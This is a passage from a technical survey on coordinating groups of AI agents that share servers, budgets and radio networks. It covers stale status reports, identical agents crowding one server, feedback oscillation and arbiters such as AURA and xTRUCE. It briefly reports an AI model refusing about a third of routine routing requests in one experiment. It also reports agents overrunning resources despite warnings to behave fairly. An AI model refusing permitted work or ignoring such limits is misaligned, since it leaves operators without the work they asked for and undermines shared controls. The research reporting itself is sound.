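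This calculation assumes that all the agents plan equally far ahead, which no owner can ensure for other owners' agents. Better information may not be enough either, because the agents in the experiment already knew the reserve's expected growth and had read a warning about heavy use. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of agents competing for scarce resources, including cheap computing time. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them.

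Negotiation could help owners agree on shares, but they would still need a way to hold one another to the agreement. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whom both Reid and colleagues and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite, found that communities can sustain shared resources. Monitoring and graduated penalties were among the conditions for success, so her findings support negotiated rules more than voluntary restraint.

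Prices can be used with enforced limits, and Reid and colleagues list prices alongside quotas. Prices can direct capacity to urgent work, whereas equal quotas give idle and busy agents the same share. But a price restrains an agent only if it has a spending limit or takes the cost into account. The overruns in Khan's catalogue happened even though model APIs already charge for tokens.

When agents can pay for priority, two of them may be able to favour each other repeatedly and delay the rest. This was possible in one of Huang, Jiang and colleagues' simulations, where agents could pay a fee to secure a place in the queue for cheap computing time.

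The evidence favours an enforced limit on total use, with prices or negotiation to divide that total among agents. The limit may need to change with the state of the resource. For example, a quota of 2.29 kWh per agent matches the electricity reserve's growth when the reserve is half full. If the reserve falls to 15 kWh, growth drops to about 6.9 kWh per round, and the same quota would drain it.

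### Overload within budget

A budget limits how much a group uses, but not when. The example service can handle 10 calls a second, or 36,000 an hour. If 100 agents may each make 100 calls an hour, their combined budget is less than a third of that capacity. But if each agent sends five calls in the same second, 500 calls arrive at once and the last one waits about 50 seconds. With a timeout of 4 seconds, more than 450 of them fail, even though every agent is well within its budget.

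A budget can even cause such a burst. If all allowances reset at midnight, the agents that have used theirs up resume work together. An operator can stagger the resets or refill each allowance gradually. With gradual refills, an agent that can save up b calls and receives ρ new ones per second can send at most b + ρt calls in t seconds. One hundred agents that have each saved five calls can still send 500 at once, so the service also needs admission control.

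## Two servers, a late status report and agents that choose alike

Admission control can hold back a burst of calls at one server, but it can't send work to a second server left idle because all the agents chose the first. In the preprint *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured how much work a group loses this way. The agents were commercial language models, and the two servers, A and B, were simulated.

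Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. A server that received more jobs than it could handle picked some by lottery and refused the rest. Refused jobs did not queue, so their agents had to try again in the next round. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job and could not communicate with the others or see what they were about to choose.

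### Request counts and crowding

In a control experiment without an outage, server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. Twelve groups of agents running GPT-6 Luna got a shared report on how many requests each server had received, completed and refused in the previous round.

All 12 groups followed the same sequence. In the first round, all 16 agents chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten refused agents then switched to B, which had been idle but could complete only two jobs. The remaining eight returned to A. On average, a job finished 1.25 rounds later than if its first attempt had succeeded.

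When the report left out the counts, refused agents mostly tried A again, and the average delay fell to 0.83 rounds. The average would have been 0.5 rounds if the agents had filled both servers from the start. The counts also slowed agents running Claude Haiku 5.5, though by less (1.02 rounds with the counts, 0.90 without).

### A recovery missing from the report

In the main experiment, server A was down for two rounds and then recovered. Every agent received a status report describing each server's capacity two rounds earlier.

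| Round | A's capacity | A's capacity in the report | B's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The report included the time of each observation, but its figure for A was out of date in every round. All 16 jobs could still finish on time, because B could complete two jobs in each of the first two rounds and the two servers together could complete eight in each of the last two rounds.

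Here the request counts had the opposite effect. When Haiku agents received a detailed status report but no explanation of how A might recover, they missed 19.8 percent of deadlines with the counts and 74.0 percent without them. In nine of the 12 groups that saw the counts, at least one agent succeeded at A in the third round, so the others could learn of it before their last decision. In the groups without counts, no agent tried A after it had recovered.

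The same counts can do harm in one case and good in the other because they show both how crowded a server is and whether it has completed a job. If every agent acts on a report that one server is crowded, the crowd moves to the other server and the report is no longer true. Evidence that a server has completed a job remains useful however many agents read it, provided that the server does not fail again.

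The counts can't show that a server has recovered until an agent succeeds there. When the status report was shorter, Luna missed 60.9 percent of deadlines with the counts and 63.5 percent without them, and no agent in either condition succeeded at A early enough to inform the others. In a repeat with the counts, Luna missed 62.5 percent, or ten of 16 jobs, as expected if all the agents try A in the first round, fail, and then use only B.

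### Getting an agent to try the server

Ezaki and colleagues found that a short explanation could prompt the first attempt. In 69 words added to the instructions, they told the agents that A might be down at the start, could recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay up. They did not tell the agents when A would recover or ask them to test it. With this explanation, Luna missed 6.8 percent of deadlines in the condition where it had previously missed 60.9 percent. A reminder of similar length that the report might be out of date lowered the figure only to 51.6 percent. The agents apparently needed to know what could have changed, as well as that the report was old.

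To isolate the first attempt, the researchers had a program send every job to B for two rounds. The 12 remaining agents then chose freely, without seeing request counts. When the instructions did not explain how A could recover, Luna and Haiku did not choose A in any of their 1,152 decisions.

With the explanation, the agents' choice depended on the layout of the status report. With the compact layout, which gave one observation time for the whole report, about 1 percent of agents chose A. The detailed layout gave each server its own observation time, repeated the delayed figures and added some labels. With it, 58.3 percent of Luna agents and 99.3 percent of Haiku agents chose A. In a separate test, giving each server its own observation time alone raised the share of agents choosing A by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku.

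Haiku's agents responded more strongly than Luna's but completed less work. In 11 of Haiku's 12 groups, no agent used server B, and the groups completed an average of 6.1 of eight possible jobs. Luna's agents used both servers in every group and completed an average of 7.5 jobs.

### Nine jobs and one round left

The last round gives the clearest measure of the loss. The researchers' program again made the earlier choices, so seven jobs were done and nine remained. One agent had succeeded at A in the third round, but the late report still listed A as down. The nine remaining agents all received the same prompt, which in one condition included a record of that success.

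If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. When nobody waits, b is 9 − m.

| Agents choosing A, of 9 | Completed at A | Completed at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Eight is the most any group can complete, and reaching it takes six or seven agents at A. Agents that cannot coordinate can only choose at random. If each chooses A independently with probability p, the expected number of completions is

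Σ (9 choose m) p^m (1 − p)^(9 − m) × [min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)], summed from m = 0 to 9.

This is highest at p ≈ 0.74, where it is about 7.4. At p = 1, when everyone goes to A, it is 6.

Selfishness doesn't explain a unanimous choice of A, because an agent that joins eight others there succeeds with probability 6/9 but would certainly succeed if it alone chose B. If selfish agents knew both capacities and the number of agents remaining, each would choose A with probability 0.81 in the symmetric equilibrium, and the group would complete about 7.3 jobs on average.

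Ezaki and colleagues ran this round with five models and 24 groups per condition. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight. In the last column, each agent received its own random number, with no instructions on how to use it.

| Model | No record of A's success | Record shared | Record shared, with a random number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
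| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Given only the record, no model reached 7.4. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent all or nearly all of their requests to server A. Gemini's agents used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to B, the smaller one.

Only Sol clearly gained from the record in this test, because many agents running the other models already chose A without it. The share that did so varied between runs of the same prompt on different dates, from 27 to 52 percent for Luna. The record's effect on Luna therefore ranged from 1.83 more jobs to 0.25 fewer. Crowding at A after agents saw the record varied much less.

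### When crowding costs nothing

Crowding wastes work only if the chosen server can't finish all the jobs before the deadline. Suppose n jobs remain, the servers can complete a and b jobs per round, and h rounds are left. If every agent chooses A each time, the group loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs that it could have completed. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, the loss is 8 − 6, or two jobs. With six jobs it is zero, because they all fit on A. It is also zero with nine jobs and two rounds, because A can complete six jobs and then the other three.

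Haiku's agents always chose A after seeing the record, and their losses matched the formula exactly in every setting. The extra round prevented missed deadlines but not delay. Three jobs waited for the second round, whereas only one would have waited if the agents had used both servers.

Accurate news can even reduce how much work gets done. When server A recovered to a capacity of only three, the record raised the share of Luna agents choosing A from 36 to 91 percent, and completions fell from 4.71 to 3.75 out of five.

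These losses come from a simulation whose servers keep no queue. If A had a queue, crowding there could also cause timeouts and duplicate executions, which the simulation did not include.

### Why identical agents don't divide the work

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. If agents i and j share a policy π (a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities for its actions) and make equivalent observations, then π(o_i) = π(o_j). Sending one agent to A and the other to B therefore requires something beyond the shared policy, such as randomness or an assigned role.

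Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same prompt. But their answers will rarely differ if the model chooses A with a probability near 1. Luna came close to the best random result in one condition, with the compact report, where its agents chose A 74 percent of the time and completed 7.33 jobs. With the detailed report, they chose A 98 percent of the time and completed 6.17 jobs.

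To check this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues estimated the probability of each choice from 11 groups, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth would complete, assuming its agents chose independently. Across 72 conditions, the predicted averages differed from the observed ones by about 0.03 jobs. Identical choice probabilities were therefore enough to explain the average loss, without any agent influencing another.

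Other experiments have found the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model tended to make the same choice in games that required different choices. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that agents acting only on a shared observation all went for the same target or, in a simulated kitchen, to the same workstation.

More reasoning did not solve the problem in the server experiment, where Sol and Opus both crowded A with medium reasoning effort. Telling the agents that nine of them remained did not reliably help either. Haiku still always chose A, while Luna chose A more often than before with the compact report and less often with the detailed one. A shared message about what others may do can also align the agents' choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a warning that others would follow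 a traffic tip kept one road crowded.

### A rule for dividing the work

A rule can divide the work among agents. In the server study, each agent received a private random number between 0 and 1, and the rule sent those with a number below 0.22, or about two in nine, to B. The first version of the rule let the other agents choose freely. It raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also chose B. In a later run, in which the agents were told how many remained, Luna completed 7.67 jobs under the same rule. The result was hard to predict while some agents could choose freely.

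The second version sent all the other agents to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, while Luna completed 7.42. Agents that follow it exactly can still complete fewer than eight jobs, because the number sent to B depends on chance. About 38 percent of the time, fewer than two of the nine independent draws fall below 0.22, which leaves B partly idle.

### Distinct numbers without a rule

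Sol and Gemini improved when each agent received a random number and no rule. In one test, Sol chose B in none of the 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7, and in 44 of the 66 where it was higher. Sol seems to have used the number to decide, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

The number could have helped by being in the prompt, or because it differed between agents. To find out which, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one condition, the nine agents with the same number formed a group. In the other, the researchers rearranged the numbers so that each group had nine different ones. The full set of prompts was the same in both conditions.

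| Model | No number | Same number within each group | Different numbers within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when the agents in a group shared a number and in 158 when they did not, but the split within groups changed. With a shared number, 17 of Sol's 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B, where they completed only two to four jobs in all. With different numbers, most groups used both servers.

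The remedy failed for Haiku, which always chose A, and the small gain for Luna could easily be chance. This comparison did not include Opus. In the earlier test with private numbers, Opus refused 72 of 216 requests, and the simulation treated each refusal as a decision to wait. An operator would therefore have to test the method on each model.

### Identifiers that only look different

Real prompts often contain identifiers for agents, requests or records, and a model may use them as it would a random number. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this in groups of four agents. Each agent decided whether to participate, and the group aimed for a third of its members to do so. The loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that participated.

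If n agents participate independently with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance and the second from a wrong average rate. With four agents and p = q = 1/3, the loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice, chance variation no longer averages out, so the first term becomes p(1 − p) and the loss rises fourfold to 0.222. By the same formula, the loss would rise fiftyfold in a group of fifty.

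The measured losses were close to both values. When each agent had its own random identifier or random number, groups running GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses of 0.041 to 0.051. When all four agents saw the same random identifier, the loss was 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. About nine in ten of these groups chose unanimously, compared with about two in ten expected from independent choices.

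The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a large number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. This explains a second failure, in which the identifiers were all different. Many databases and programs use identifiers that begin with their creation time. Four such identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits, and at present they all fall in the lowest 1 percent of the range. With these identifiers, at least 93 percent of the agents participated, and the loss was about 0.37 to 0.39, worse than with a shared identifier.

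Labels and instructions changed the effect without removing it. When the prompt labeled the shared identifier as belonging to a record instead of an agent, 59 percent of Sol's groups were still unanimous. When the prompt included both shared and private identifiers, agents mainly relied on their private ones, and the loss stayed near the level with private identifiers alone. The researchers also told agents to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents", but with a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous.

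Using several models may not help much if they all apply the same rule. Given identical identifiers, Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent expected by chance. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test groups that mixed the models.

### How the report describes the state

The layout of the status report affected how many agents tried A. In an earlier experiment, the way a report described the group's state decided whether the agents fell into step at all. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Its position x then changed by

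x(t + 1) = x(t) + ω + K f(t),

where ω is the agent's own steady drift, f is 1, 0 or −1 depending on its choice, and K sets how far a choice moves it. No instruction told the agents to gather in one place.

One description summarised the other agents' positions in six numbers. The remaining two were histograms that divided the circle into 24 sections and gave the share of agents in each. The histograms differed only in whether they labelled each section by its centre or its limits. The researchers measured alignment on a scale from 0, for agents spread evenly around the circle, to 1, for agents all in one place. The table shows how many of six runs ended with an alignment of 0.9 or above.

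| Model and strength of movement, K | Six-number summary | Histogram with centres | Histogram with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 0.08 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The description that led GPT's agents to choose alike led Claude's to choose differently, and the reverse was true at the stronger setting. An operator who chose a format because it made one model's agents choose differently could therefore get the opposite result after changing models.

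As a group runs, different descriptions soon lead to different states, which makes it hard to tell whether the description or the state caused a choice. The researchers therefore took 48 states from the GPT runs, showed GPT each one under all three descriptions, and compared the probabilities of the three actions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference between descriptions was 0.344, compared with 0.092 when they repeated the same description. The two histograms differed by 0.290 although they carried the same information.

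In a further test, GPT received the same six-number summary as text, as a table, or as text with irrelevant material added. Its choices differed between versions here too, and the irrelevant material had the largest effect. The researchers did not test whether changes in presentation alone can make a whole group of agents choose alike.

The agents on the circle had no task, so alignment was neither a success nor a failure. The experiment also used few starting positions and only two models in its groups. The results give operators a reason to test a status report's format with a whole group of agents, but they don't identify a format that would spread agents across servers.

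### What an operator can change

A fresher report has the largest effect when agents rely on it to learn that a server has recovered. In one condition of the server study, Luna missed 64.6 percent of deadlines with a report two rounds old and none with a current one. But a fresher report can also lead agents to crowd the recovered server. In the last-round test without an explanation of A's recovery, a report one round old moved all of Haiku's agents from B to A, which raised completions from two to six but left B idle. Delay also limits how strongly agents can respond to a signal before the group starts to oscillate.

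An operator can also choose what to include in the report. Request counts helped Haiku discover the recovery but slowed the groups when both servers worked. The last-round test suggests a compromise, because its record showed only that A had completed a job, not how many agents had gone to each server. An operator could report recoveries and a separate observation time for each server, but omit the traffic counts. Extra information can also make results worse, however. When the report was one round old and the instructions explained A's possible recovery, Luna missed 13.0 percent of deadlines with the detailed report alone. Adding the success record sent every agent to A and raised the figure to 18.8 percent.

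An operator can spread the agents across servers by giving each one a different input. A fresh random number from the operator's own software is safer than an identifier that may contain a shared timestamp. The number works best with a rule that determines every agent's choice, since Haiku ignored the number without one. Similarly, the random delay that clients add before a retry spreads their requests over time.

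Random numbers still leave some capacity unused. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one at a time and subtracts each from the capacity still free. They propose comparing it with a simple scheduler that does the same. Either could fill all eight places in the last round if it had the true capacities. With only the late report, which shows no capacity at A, it would send two jobs to B and hold back the other seven. It would therefore also need a way to detect that A has recovered, such as the single trial call that a circuit breaker lets through.

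## Damping the feedback between two agents that adjust one radio network

The agents in the server experiment chose where to send a job. Agents can also overshoot when they choose how much to demand from a single service. If each agent cuts its demand during an overload without allowing for the others' cuts, the group cuts too much, sees spare capacity and then raises its demand too far. Late reports make this worse, because the agents keep correcting an excess they have already removed.

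### Group size and delay

Suppose N agents share a service, and x(t) is the amount by which their total demand exceeds capacity in round t. Each agent lowers its demand by a fraction k of the excess in its latest report, which is d rounds old. When the excess is negative, the agents raise their demand by the same rule. The excess then follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − N k x(t − d).

It dies out only if

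0 < N k < 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)),

a condition that Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The product N k is the group's gain, the size of its combined correction relative to the excess it saw.

| Delay in rounds, d | Gain must stay below | Largest group that settles with k = 0.05 | With 50 agents, k must stay below |
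|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 39 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.003 |

With k = 0.05, 15 agents have a gain of 0.75. If an excess of 100 appears suddenly and reports are one round old, the excess in successive rounds is 100, 100, 25, −50, −69, −31, 20 and 44, and the swings slowly shrink. If reports are two rounds old, demand falls to 144 below capacity, then rises to 184 above it, and the swings keep growing. Fifty agents have a gain of 2.5 and oscillate even with fresh reports, because each round multiplies the excess by 1 − 2.5, or −1.5.

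A gain below the limit prevents lasting oscillation but not overshoot. With a delay of one round, the excess decays without changing sign only if the gain is at most 0.25, which allows at most five agents at k = 0.05.

This idealised linear model assumes that all agents respond equally, act in every round and receive reports of the same age. Real demand can't fall below zero or rise forever, so growing swings would probably become a repeating cycle between two extremes.

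### Two agents with opposed aims

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) studied agents that adjust different settings of one system. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. In an open RAN (O-RAN), programs from different companies can adjust the same base station. The base station in this study had 51 resource blocks, which are units of radio capacity that it assigns to devices in each short time slot.

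Two services shared the station. Each had a quota that limited how many blocks its devices could receive. If the quotas added up to more than a cap on the total, the station scaled both down.

Two agents adjusted these settings every 5 seconds, in steps of two blocks. The quota agent raised the first service's quota when its delay exceeded 18 milliseconds, and raised the second service's quota when its throughput fell below 8 megabits a second. The energy agent lowered the cap when devices used less than 72 percent of it and raised it when they used more than 92 percent. Neither agent could see the other's goals or actions. Both followed fixed rules and used no language model, so that Natanzi and Tang could attribute any instability to their interaction.

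Each agent's correction can trigger one from the other. The quota agent adds blocks to give the first service headroom. The energy agent treats the unused blocks as waste and lowers the cap. The lower cap leaves the first service with less capacity, so its delay rises and the quota agent asks for more blocks.

Natanzi and Tang define the loop's gain, g, as the product of the two agents' responses. Suppose the quota agent needs two more blocks for each block cut from the cap, and the energy agent cuts 0.75 blocks for each block added to the quota. Then g is 1.5, and a cut of one block leads to a further cut of 1.5. Their first proposition is that if g exceeds one and the agents act on readings at least one control period old, the settings enter a repeating cycle. The swing is at least the step size times the delay, measured in control periods and rounded up to a whole number. With steps of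 two blocks, a delay of about 7 seconds and a period of 5 seconds, the delay rounds up to two periods and the swing is at least four blocks.

The paper only sketches the proof, and the sketch has a gap. It shows that the settings can't settle at the point where both agents just meet their targets, but it doesn't rule out an extreme, such as the lowest possible cap. The settings could settle there because the two responses reinforce each other.

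### Two surges on a testbed

The testbed ran real 5G software with a simulated radio link on one server. Natanzi and Tang ran each arrangement five times. Each run lasted six minutes and included two 90-second surges in traffic to the first service. The table shows the average movement of the settings, leaving out the first 40 seconds, and the share of measurements that missed each service's target.

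| Arrangement | Movement of the first service's quota, blocks | Movement of the cap, blocks | Movement of the cap from the second surge on, blocks | First service too slow | Second service below its throughput target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Quota agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, acting directly | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
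| Both agents, with arbitration | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

In three of the five repetitions with both agents acting directly, the cap moved again from the second surge onward, by two, two and six blocks. Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents destabilise the network together although neither does so alone. The experiment can't establish this, because they never ran the energy agent alone. The quota agent has no control over the cap, so the zero in its row was inevitable. The energy agent might have moved the cap by itself as traffic rose and fell.

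The results are also weak evidence for a repeating cycle. Four of the five repetitions moved less than the predicted four blocks, and two did not move at all in the last 150 seconds. Natanzi and Tang did not measure g, and they left tests with different step sizes and delays to later work, so the testbed does not show how step size or delay affects stability.

The second service's shortage also did not depend on the conflict between the agents, since it was worse with the quota agent alone. The simulated radio link was so noisy that the first service missed its delay target most of the time in every arrangement, even without agents. The quota agent therefore had a constant reason to ask for more blocks, but getting them barely helped.

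### An arbiter with three checks

Natanzi and Tang's remedy, AURA, is an arbiter, a program that decides which of the agents' proposed changes take effect. Each proposal declares the change it would make and its priority. AURA admits it only if it passes three checks:

- The quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the station's 51 blocks, and the first service must keep a minimum quota.
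- The setting must not have changed in the past 8 seconds.
- The change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, those that restore a service's delay target come first, then those for throughput, then those that save energy. When AURA rejects a proposal, it sends the agent the reason.

A second proposition is that under these rules the agents make a finite number of changes and then stop at settings within all the limits. This requires the waiting time to be longer than the loop delay, which is the time an agent needs to see the effect of a change. Natanzi and Tang estimated that this delay was about 7 seconds, most of which was the agents' 5-second period, so they chose a waiting time of 8 seconds.

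The proof, again only sketched, assumes that each admitted change improves the most important unmet target without harming a more important one. AURA's checks can't ensure this, because they cover quotas and the cap, not measured delay or throughput. The waiting time also applies to each setting separately, so the quota agent may act on a delay measurement taken before the cap last changed. AURA accepts each proposal's declared effect without verifying it.

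In the test, AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 because total quotas would have exceeded the cap and 11 because of the waiting time. The minimum step size caused no rejections, since every step was two blocks.

The settings hardly moved because of their starting values. The quotas started at 22 and 18 blocks and the cap at 48, which left eight blocks free. The settings came to rest near quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44, where the quota agent could not add a block and the energy agent could not remove one. AURA ended the conflict mainly by blocking both agents once they had used up the free blocks.

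This protected the second service, but the first missed its delay target more often than in any other arrangement. With the settings fixed at the same values and no agents, the miss rate was 87.0 percent, so the values account for only part of the increase. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap as one change, which AURA can't yet handle.

Arbitration also slows the agents. They act every 5 seconds, so a waiting time of 8 seconds allows one change to a setting every 10 seconds. Five steps then take 40 seconds from first to last, compared with 20 without the arbiter. Over a full run, the cap moved by about 19 blocks without arbitration and four under AURA, so arbitration may have prevented some of the possible energy saving. Natanzi and Tang did not measure energy use.

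### Smaller steps and longer intervals

An operator can reduce the gain by making each agent respond less. In the linear model, k has to be inversely proportional to the number of agents, so a setting that works for 10 may fail for 50. AIMD, the rule HiveMind uses, takes small steps only when adding load.

In load balancing, the strongest possible response to reported queue lengths is to send every task to the server with the shortest queue. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* simulated this with 100 servers at 90 percent load and a public list of queue lengths updated at intervals. Choosing the shortest queue was best when the list was current, but even short intervals between updates made it worse than choosing a server at random, because all new tasks went to the few servers that looked idle until the next update. Picking two servers at random and joining the shorter queue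 did best over a wide range of intervals. With very long intervals, picking one server at random was better than comparing two.

Later work found the same problem in other systems. *PSP* (2026), a study of data-centre networks, describes choosing the shortest queue from old reports as high-gain feedback that turns small fluctuations into lasting oscillations. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) also recommends some randomness when reports are very late.

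Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, calculated how late a report can be before two queues start to oscillate. Customers arrive at rate λ and favour the queue that was shorter Δ time units ago. Each customer stays for an average of 1/μ. Near balance, the difference v between the queues follows

dv/dt = −(λ/2) v(t − Δ) − μ v(t).

The first term is the delayed correction, as in the model of N agents, and λ/2 is its gain. The second term reduces the difference as customers leave. If λ is greater than 2μ, the queues oscillate once Δ exceeds

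2 arccos(−2μ/λ)/√(λ² − 4μ²).

With λ = 10 and μ = 1, this limit is about 0.36, or roughly a third of a customer's average stay. Doubling the arrival rate lowers it to about 0.17.

Agents can also wait until the effect of their last correction appears in the reports. With reports two rounds old, 15 agents at k = 0.05 oscillate if they act in every round. If they all act only in every third round, each correction uses a report that includes the effect of the previous one, and the excess falls by 75 percent with each correction. AURA's waiting time serves this purpose. Waiting would not stabilise 50 agents, because their combined gain of 2.5 is too high even with fresh reports.

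### Staggered timing

If agents take turns, fewer of them correct the same excess at once. With fresh reports, 50 agents at k = 0.05 settle if they split into two groups that act in alternate rounds, because the gain in each round falls to 1.25. With reports two rounds old, they need at least five groups.

The agents can instead all act in every round but use reports of different ages. Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup (2005), in *A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations*, quote the limit for this case. For m equal groups whose reports are spaced l rounds apart, with the oldest a rounds old, the total gain must stay below

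2m sin(π/2M) sin(lπ/2M)/sin(mlπ/2M), where M = 2a + 1 − (m − 1)l.

The limit is about 0.71 for three groups with reports one, two and three rounds old. It is 0.62 if all three use reports two rounds old, so the gain from mixing ages is small here.

Mixing helped much more in Mitzenmacher's simulations. All the strategies that used reports did far better when each task received queue lengths of a random age than when the reports had a fixed delay equal to the average age. Tasks that arrived together received different reports and joined different queues, and some of the reports were almost current. A wider spread of ages also helped, with ages between 0 and 2T giving better results than ages between T/2 and 3T/2.

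A moving average also combines old and recent readings. In Pender and colleagues' example with λ = 10, the queues settled when customers saw an average over the past 2 time units, although the data were 1 unit old on average. The queues oscillated when the average covered 4 units.

### Dead bands

A dead band is a range of values within which an agent makes no correction. It must be wide enough that agents don't step past it before their reports show they have reached it. If N agents each change their demand by a fixed step s every round until a report shows total demand inside the band, and reports are d rounds old, the band must be about (d + 1)Ns wide. Fifty agents with steps of 0.02 calls a second and reports two rounds old need a band of 3 calls a second, nearly a third of the example service's capacity.

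Dead bands also show whether two agents' goals conflict at all. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, describe each radio agent by a target r and a tolerance δ. Two agents that watch the same measurement are compatible if

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂,

which means that their acceptable ranges overlap. For a larger group, it is enough to check every pair.

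They tested this in simulation with two agents that controlled the same resource blocks, one to raise throughput and the other to save energy. The agents' targets were 7 megabits a second apart, and each had a tolerance of 11, so their acceptable ranges overlapped. Once there was enough traffic to reach the overlap, the agents shared control and throughput strayed outside their ranges by about 0.2 percent on average. Giving one agent priority raised that average to about 4 percent, so arbitration made the result worse when the agents had no real conflict.

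The station may have no setting that reaches the overlap between the agents' acceptable ranges. In another test, with tolerances of 10, the ranges overlapped until the targets were 20 apart. But the station offered only six settings for the number of blocks, and once the targets were more than about 18 apart, none of these produced a throughput inside the overlap, and deviation rose to about 5.8 percent. Natanzi and Tang's quota agent had a similar problem: no available quota reliably brought the delay below 18 milliseconds.

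### One arbiter for all changes

AURA accepts or rejects each change as it arrives. An arbiter can instead collect the agents' goals and choose all the settings itself, which lets it raise a quota and a cap together. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds such an arbiter for radio networks and tests it with live agents running ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The arbiter never relaxes physical limits or the operator's rules. If it can't meet every target, it relaxes the targets in the operator's order of priority and tells the agents which ones it missed, by how much, and because of which limits.

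In simulation, the language-model agents corrected impossible requests within three rounds of such reports. Targets went unmet in 24 to 29 percent of rounds, compared with 79 to 99 percent under the alternatives. Unlike AURA, the arbiter needs a model of how settings affect performance in order to choose them. It acts every 100 milliseconds without waiting for slow agents. If a calculation runs late, it uses a safe action that it has already checked.

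A central program can also correct for late reports by tracking its own recent actions. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, a dispatcher that increased the listed queue length for each task it sent outperformed two random choices when updates were infrequent. Similarly, *RouteBalance* (2026), a router for language-model servers, supplements the servers' delayed load readings with a count of the requests it has sent that are still in progress.

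### The price of a slower response

Damping also slows the response to real change. Suppose 55 agents send 11 calls a second to the example service, which can handle 10, and correct their demand every 5 seconds. In the linear model, the excess summed over all rounds is x(0)/(N k). With a gain N k of 0.25, the sum is 4 calls a second, so about 20 calls (4 × 5) join the queue before demand falls to capacity. A new call then waits about 2 seconds. With a gain of 0.05, about 100 calls join and the wait reaches 10 seconds.

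If the agents time out after 4 seconds, the weaker response lets retries begin before the correction is complete, and those retries can sustain the overload. Even with the stronger response, the queue stays at about 20 calls because the agents stop correcting once demand equals capacity. To clear the queue, they have to aim for demand somewhat below capacity.

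## Isolating failure domains with separate pools, cells and providers

When a service breaks down, isolation can keep the fault from reaching agents in other failure domains, while damping, budgets and admission rules can't help the agents that depend on that service. Isolation is hard to achieve because domains that look separate often depend on the same component.

### An empty address record at Amazon

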